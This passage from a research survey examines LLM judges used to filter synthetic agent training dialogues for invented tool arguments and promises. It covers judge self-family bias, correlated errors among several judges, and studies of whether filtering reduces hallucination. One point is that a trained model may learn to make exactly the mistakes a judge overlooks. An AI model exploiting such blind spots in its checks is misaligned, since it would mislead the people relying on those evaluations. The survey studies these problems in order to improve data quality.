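The five judges in DialFork also located the start of a fault more accurately when they knew the procedure. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.5 turns without it, and between 1.8 and 2.6 with it. A developer who masked only the turn that the judge named would often mask a sound message and train on the faulty one.

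The responsible step appears to be harder to locate in longer dialogues. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of AgentHallu dialogues with at most five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Some of the drop comes from having more steps to choose from, since a random guess is right 20% of the time among five steps and 9% among eleven. Liu and colleagues break down the location results by length, but this gives little evidence about whether judges also miss more faults in long dialogues.

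### Does a judge favour its own model family?

Many developers judge dialogues with the same model that wrote them, or a closely related one. Liang and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3-32B for both tasks. If judges score dialogues from their own model family more leniently, such a filter would miss more faults.

Some recent evidence suggests that judges favor agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored customer-service agents on how they handled complaints, and each favored agents from its own family most. GPT-5 showed the weakest preference. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same set of agents. Opus scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points larger, on a seven-point scale, than the corresponding gap for other agents. This difference doesn't show which judge was biased,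 because it would also appear if GPT-5.5 had been too harsh on Claude agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in almost the same order.

A judge might also prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) separated the two by subtracting human ratings of the same answers and the average score from judges in other families. The remaining preference was close to zero for all three families tested. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong evidence that leading models favour their own family.

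These studies all concern scores for quality or safety. A judge could give its own family's replies an extra half point for style and still notice an invented store credit. DialFork provides weak evidence about fault detection, because Gemma4-31B judged dialogues it had written. Without the procedure, it flagged the fewest sound dialogues of the five judges and caught fewer faulty ones than three of them. This is consistent with leniency, but Gemma may be just as lenient with other models' dialogues.

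When Burdisso and colleagues chose a judge to check their whole collection, they excluded Gemma4-31B because it had generated the data, even though it agreed best with human annotators in the selection tests. This precaution loses little accuracy if another model is nearly as good. If the alternative is much weaker, the loss of accuracy could easily do more harm than a modest bias. A developer can test for such a bias by having people label dialogues from two generators and comparing each judge's recall on both.

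### Do several judges help?

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models erred on the same 1,000 or so items. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, their combined vote is about as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In about half of those unanimous mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. In a filter, that kind of mistake would remove a sound dialogue however many judges voted.

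*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten open models that compared pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten models equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Choosing models from different families or varying the prompts did not remove the shared errors.

Even moderate correlation between judges' errors undoes much of the benefit of voting. In the earlier example, three judges each wrongly flag 1% of sound tool calls. With a correlation of 0.391, any given pair of judges both wrongly flag about 0.4% of sound calls, so the majority must be wrong at least that often. If errors on different calls are independent, the share of sound 16-call dialogues lost rises from about 0.5% with uncorrelated judges to at least 6%. That is still better than the 15% lost with one judge.

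Asking the same model several times helps less. Mohammadi took three verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, with some randomness in its output, and used the majority. The majority vote had a recall of 84.3%, compared with 85.7% for a single verdict, and it wrongly flagged one sound run, while the single verdict flagged none. The vote caught only 16% of the invented promises. Repeated verdicts can reduce the kind of inconsistency o4-mini showed in MIRAGE-Bench, but they can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

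A second judge is more useful if it does a different job from the first. One could check the tool calls while the other looks for a source for every promise in the reply, and the filter could reject a dialogue if either finds a fault. This would catch more faults than a vote between two judges with the same instructions, but a false alarm from either judge would also make the filter reject a sound dialogue.

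## Does filtering improve the model trained on the data?

Filtering probably helps, but the evidence from agent dialogues is weak. Experiments on other kinds of text show that unsupported claims in training data make a model hallucinate more. For agent dialogues, the best published test of a hallucination judge measured whether agents completed their tasks rather than how often they made things up, and the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

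### How a model learns to invent

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the assistant wrote. Suppose that in 200 training dialogues the refund tool needs an email address that the user hasn't given. In 80 of them the assistant invents an address, and in the other 120 it asks for one. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, and the model invents an address with probability *π*, its average loss on that choice is

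$$L(\pi) = -0.4\log\pi - 0.6\log(1-\pi)$$

The loss is lowest at *π* = 0.4, so training pushes the model towards inventing an address 40% of the time. The 80 addresses are all different, so the model can't learn much from any one of them, but the assistant filled in the field in all of these examples.

A filter with 70% recall and a 5% false rejection rate would leave 24 dialogues with an invented address and 114 in which the agent asks for one, and the best *π* would fall to about 17%. But if the generator had invented an address in all 200 dialogues, the same filter would leave 60, all with invented addresses, and the best *π* would still be 1. A filter can only change the mix of examples, so if no dialogue shows the right behaviour, the developer has to repair some or generate new ones.

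Real models won't match the training frequencies this neatly, because they bring habits from earlier training.

### Do unsupported training claims cause hallucination?

In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on data that included corrupted facts sharply increased how often it gave the corrupted answers. This shows that a model will repeat particular falsehoods from its training data, but for filtering it matters more whether the model also learns to make up claims about new subjects.

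*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Three models wrote the training texts, and the researchers split each text into separate claims. In one version of the data, they kept only claims that an automatic checker could confirm from a reference document. In another, they kept the same number of claims at random. They then fine-tuned the models and asked about people, stories and terms that weren't in the training data. The table shows the share of claims in the new texts that the reference documents supported, first with random claims in the training data and then with checked ones:

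| Topic | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.4% → 69.5% | 43.3% → 57.8% | 42.2% → 60.5% |
| Plots | 52.1% → 67.5% | 34.5% → 50.9% | 50.5% → 59.1% |
| Medical terms | 41.1% → 60.9% | 47.9% → 54.6% | 41.2% → 57.9% |

Checking helped in all nine cases, by almost 15 points on average. Each figure is an average over three runs. The number of claims was equal, so the models did not improve simply by learning to write less. The main weakness is that the same checker selected the training claims and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write the kind of claim it accepts.

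Mistral scored only 54.9% on biographies when the researchers trained it on true claims taken from the reference documents, compared with 69.5% when they trained it on its own checked claims. They suggest that the documents contain facts the model didn't know, and that training on such facts encourages it to guess. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) filters training data for the same reason, selecting examples that fit what the model already knows.

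This is another reason to check whether claims in agent dialogues are supported rather than whether they are true. The parallel is only approximate, though, because these models answered from memory, while an agent should be reading its tool responses.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect and a substantial cost. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different versions of 3,468 question-and-answer examples and asked each resulting model for 500 biographies:

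| Answers in the training data | Supported share of claims | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the model, unchecked | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the model, checked against Wikipedia | 37.8% | 2,453 | 14 |
| Written by people, cut to what the model could recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

In the second and third rows, answers to prompts that needed no factual knowledge stayed as people had written them. Comparing the two rows suggests that filtering out unsupported claims raised the supported share by about four points but halved the number of supported claims. Prompting the model for longer answers before the check recovered some of that loss, with 3,663 supported claims and a supported share of 42.3%. The version in the last row was much more accurate, mainly because the model refused half the requests. In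 a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of claims within the model's knowledge in the training data and reproduced the effect on hallucination.

Any test of a filter has to measure how much the trained model still does for the user, as well as how often it makes unsupported claims, because a refund agent can avoid inventing amounts by declining to name any.

The evidence is less encouraging in a setting closer to customer service. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a television using passages from its manual. The model first wrote answers to 534 training questions. The researchers then trained it on those answers as they were, after one of the researchers had corrected them by hand, or after another model had corrected them. The scores are the share of claims that the manual supported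 in answers to 50 test questions:

| Training answers | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90.8% |
| Uncorrected | 88.0% |
| Corrected by hand | 88.1% |
| Corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% |
| Corrected by Llama-3-70B | 82.0% |

Correction by hand should be about as good as filtering or repair can get, and it made almost no difference. However, the test was small, and correction can't help much if most of the original answers were already sound. The last row shows that repair by a weak model can make the data worse.

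A different change to the training data seemed to help more. Annotators found hallucinations in 14 of 100 replies from the model trained on hand-corrected answers. They found only 7 when the training data consisted of synthetic questions with the model's own answers, corrected by GPT-4o, and 6 when it also included 100 examples of saying "I don't know" in a way that fitted the question. That last model also gave an appropriate "I don't know" reply more often, 31 times compared with 21. These differences are based on only 100 replies, but they fit the idea that a model needs examples of what to do when it has no answer.

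### What happened when GEM left out the judge?

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test available, training models on GEM's dialogues with and without the judge step. Their judge used the three-criterion prompt that concentrates on tool calls. They tested the models on two benchmarks, the multi-turn part of BFCL V3 and τ²-bench. The BFCL part has four categories of 200 tasks each: ordinary tasks, tasks where a needed function is missing, tasks where the user leaves out a needed value, and tasks with a lot of irrelevant data. τ²-bench simulates airline and retail customers, and agents attempt each task four times. The average is the share of attempts that succeed, and Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved at least once.

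| Score (%) | 8B, no judge | 8B, judge | 32B, no judge | 32B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL overall | 27.38 | 30.25 | 44.25 | 44.88 |
| Ordinary tasks | 37.50 | 40.00 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| Missing function | 25.00 | 30.00 | 40.50 | 40.00 |
| Missing value | 24.00 | 28.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Long context | 23.00 | 23.00 | 44.50 | 49.00 |
| τ² airline, average | 22.00 | 22.00 | 35.00 | 35.50 |
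| τ² airline, Pass@4 | 36.00 | 40.00 | 52.00 | 56.00 |
| τ² retail, average | 42.76 | 44.52 | 56.80 | 55.48 |
| τ² retail, Pass@4 | 71.05 | 75.44 | 82.46 | 86.84 |

When trained on data filtered by the judge, the 8B model solved 23 more of the 800 BFCL tasks than it did without the filtering. The 32B model solved only five more, gaining nine in the long-context category and losing four elsewhere. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge "consistently improves results", but this is too strong for the 32B model.

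The missing-value category comes closest to testing for invented arguments, because the agent should ask for the value instead of making one up. In this category, the 8B model solved eight more tasks and the 32B model solved three fewer.

In retail, the 32B model's average fell while its Pass@4 rose. The percentages fit 114 tasks with four attempts each, so the model succeeded in six fewer attempts but solved five more tasks at least once. It was therefore less reliable on the tasks it could solve. A refund agent usually gets one attempt at a real customer's request, so the average matters more than Pass@4.

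GEM's refinement step, which makes the dialogues harder and more varied, had a larger effect, adding about 4 points to the 8B model's BFCL score and 12 to the 32B model's.

### Could the gains be chance?

If we treat the two BFCL scores, *p*₁ and *p*₂, as coming from independent samples of *n* tasks, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The 8B model gained 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 and a 95% interval from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 7.3. For the 32B model, the interval runs from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 5.5. The 32B model's retail Pass@4 gain of 4.4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.8.

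Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be better. It ignores tasks that both models solved or both failed, and looks only at those where they differed. If the model trained with the judge alone solved *b* tasks, and the model trained without it alone solved *c*, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here *b* − *c* is 23, so the result would be significant at the 5% level if the two 8B models differed on fewer than about 138 of the 800 tasks. For example, 80 wins and 57 losses would be significant, but 120 wins and 97 losses would not. Xu and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't run this test.

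None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same dialogues can give different scores if the dialogues are in a different order. Xu and colleagues report one score per setting and no repeated runs.

The paper also doesn't state how many dialogues the comparison models were trained on. The filtered set had 10,000, after the judge had removed about 10%. Leaving the rejected dialogues in would have produced a set of roughly 11,100 to 11,700, depending on whether the 10% refers to all dialogues or to those that had passed the format checks. A slightly larger set would probably have favoured the unfiltered model, since training on 70,000 dialogues instead of 10,000 raised the 8B model's retail average from 44.52% to 52.19%. If the unfiltered set also had 10,000 dialogues, only about 1,000 to 1,400 of them would have been rejected by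 the judge, and we shouldn't expect a large effect from replacing that many.

Most importantly, both benchmarks measure task success, so their scores don't show whether the judge reduced unsupported claims considerably or not at all.

### Other tests of filtering

Filtering had a much clearer effect on older and dirtier data. In 2024, Iskander and colleagues followed their audit of ToolBench by training LLaMA-7B on different selections from it. They tested the models on 420 requests that they had checked or corrected by hand:

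| Training set | Examples | Requests handled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 35% | 31–39% |
| Sound user requests | 10,000 | 49% | 44–53% |
| Sound requests and tool calls | 10,000 | 52% | 47–56% |
| Original set | 73,000 | 45% | 40–49% |

A model trained on the filtered set scored 17 points higher than one trained on a random sample of the same size, and it also outscored one trained on a set seven times as large. The automatic check had flagged 84% of ToolBench, so the random sample consisted mostly of flagged examples and the contrast with the filtered set was far stronger than in GEM.

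Most of the gain came from removing flawed requests. Also checking the tool calls, including their argument values, added only three points, which is within the margin of error. But the two kinds of fault overlap, so removing flawed requests had probably already removed some of the invented arguments. On ToolAlpaca, which was cleaner before filtering, the model trained on the filtered set scored 54% and the one trained on a random set scored 48%. With only 100 test requests, each score had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

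A newer comparison comes from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLoop*. Their data consist of single requests and the tool calls that answer them, with no assistant prose. A language model, fixed rules and a syntax checker examine each example, and the language model's checks include whether the user's request supports the argument values. They trained Qwen3-4B on three versions of the data and tested it on 2,501 single-turn BFCL tasks:

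| Training data | BFCL score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.14% |
| No checks | 79.97% |
| Checks only at the end, as a filter | 82.56% |
| Checks at each stage, with repairs | 86.40% |

Training on unchecked data made the model worse. Training on filtered data left it about where it had started, and repairing faults as they arose produced most of the gain. The difference between filtered and unchecked data is 2.6 points, and the sampling error is roughly one point, so the difference is probably not due just to which tasks were chosen. But the language model judge was one of three checks, and its own contribution isn't known.

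*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) also reports that performance fell without its data filter, but that filter wasn't specific to hallucination either. Crouse and colleagues used their judge in every ablation, so their results don't show what it contributed. Their model scored about 3% lower on BFCL's multi-turn tasks when they removed the step that rewrites each tool call from the user's request. The judge had also filtered the data produced without this step, so it apparently missed some of the faults that the step removes. They suspect that these faults were tool calls the user's request didn't support.

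### Filtering by steps or by final answers

A filter for unsupported claims judges how an agent reached its answer, while many pipelines check only whether the final answer is right. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, compared these approaches. Gemma 2 27B answered 10,000 questions with the help of a search tool, five times each. The researchers then built four training sets with equal numbers of dialogues:

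1. No filtering.
2. Process filtering, which kept a dialogue if Gemini 1.5 Pro considered every step reasonable given what came before it.
3. Outcome filtering, which kept a dialogue if its final answer was correct.
4. Both filters together.

With reinforcement learning, the highest accuracy came from process filtering alone, which judges the steps and ignores the answers. Outcome filtering usually did worse than no filtering. Supervised fine-tuning, however, worked better with both filters than with process filtering alone, though even with both, the trained model was less accurate than the original.

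In this form of reinforcement learning, the stored dialogue supplies only the context. The model writes its own next step and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores it, so the model gets no reward for copying a bad step from the data. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce every step, including a wrong final answer. Goldie and colleagues offer a related explanation, that reinforcement learning benefits from seeing both good and bad examples while fine-tuning tends to memorise.

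This suggests that developers who fine-tune on agent dialogues should use both kinds of check where a correct answer exists. It is weaker evidence about hallucination judges, because a "reasonable" step can still contain an unsupported claim, and the benchmarks again scored only final answers.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered agent dialogues in equal numbers and then counted the trained models' unsupported claims. A developer could do it as follows:

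1. Generate one pool of dialogues and draw three training sets of 2,000 from it: a random sample, a sample that the judge accepted, and a sample in which people had found no unsupported claims.
2. Match the sets for length and type of task, since filters tend to remove long dialogues.
3. Fine-tune the same model on each set, five times with different random seeds.
4. Give all the models the same new tasks, including some where the user leaves out a detail or a tool returns nothing usable.
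5. Have people count unsupported claims without knowing which model made them, and record task success and unnecessary refusals too.

Crouse and colleagues trained on only 2,000 examples, so that many should be enough to show an effect. If a fifth of the pool is faulty, people would need to read about 2,500 dialogues to find 2,000 sound ones. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over 400 hours.

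The test also has to be large enough. If filtering reduces the share of conversations with an unsupported claim from 20% to 15%, an unpaired test would need about 900 conversations per training set to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a gain as small as the 8B model's on BFCL, it would need about 3,900. A language model could label most of the conversations if people checked a sample, but it should be a different model from the filter's judge. Otherwise, the trained model might score well just by making the mistakes that this judge overlooks.

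Comparing models trained on the random and judge-filtered sets would show how much the judge improves performance, and comparing models trained on the judge-filtered and human-cleaned sets would show how much its mistakes reduce performance. If even the model trained on the human-cleaned set did no better than the one trained on the random set, unsupported claims at that frequency would be doing little harm, and the developer could spend the money on harder dialogues instead of filtering.
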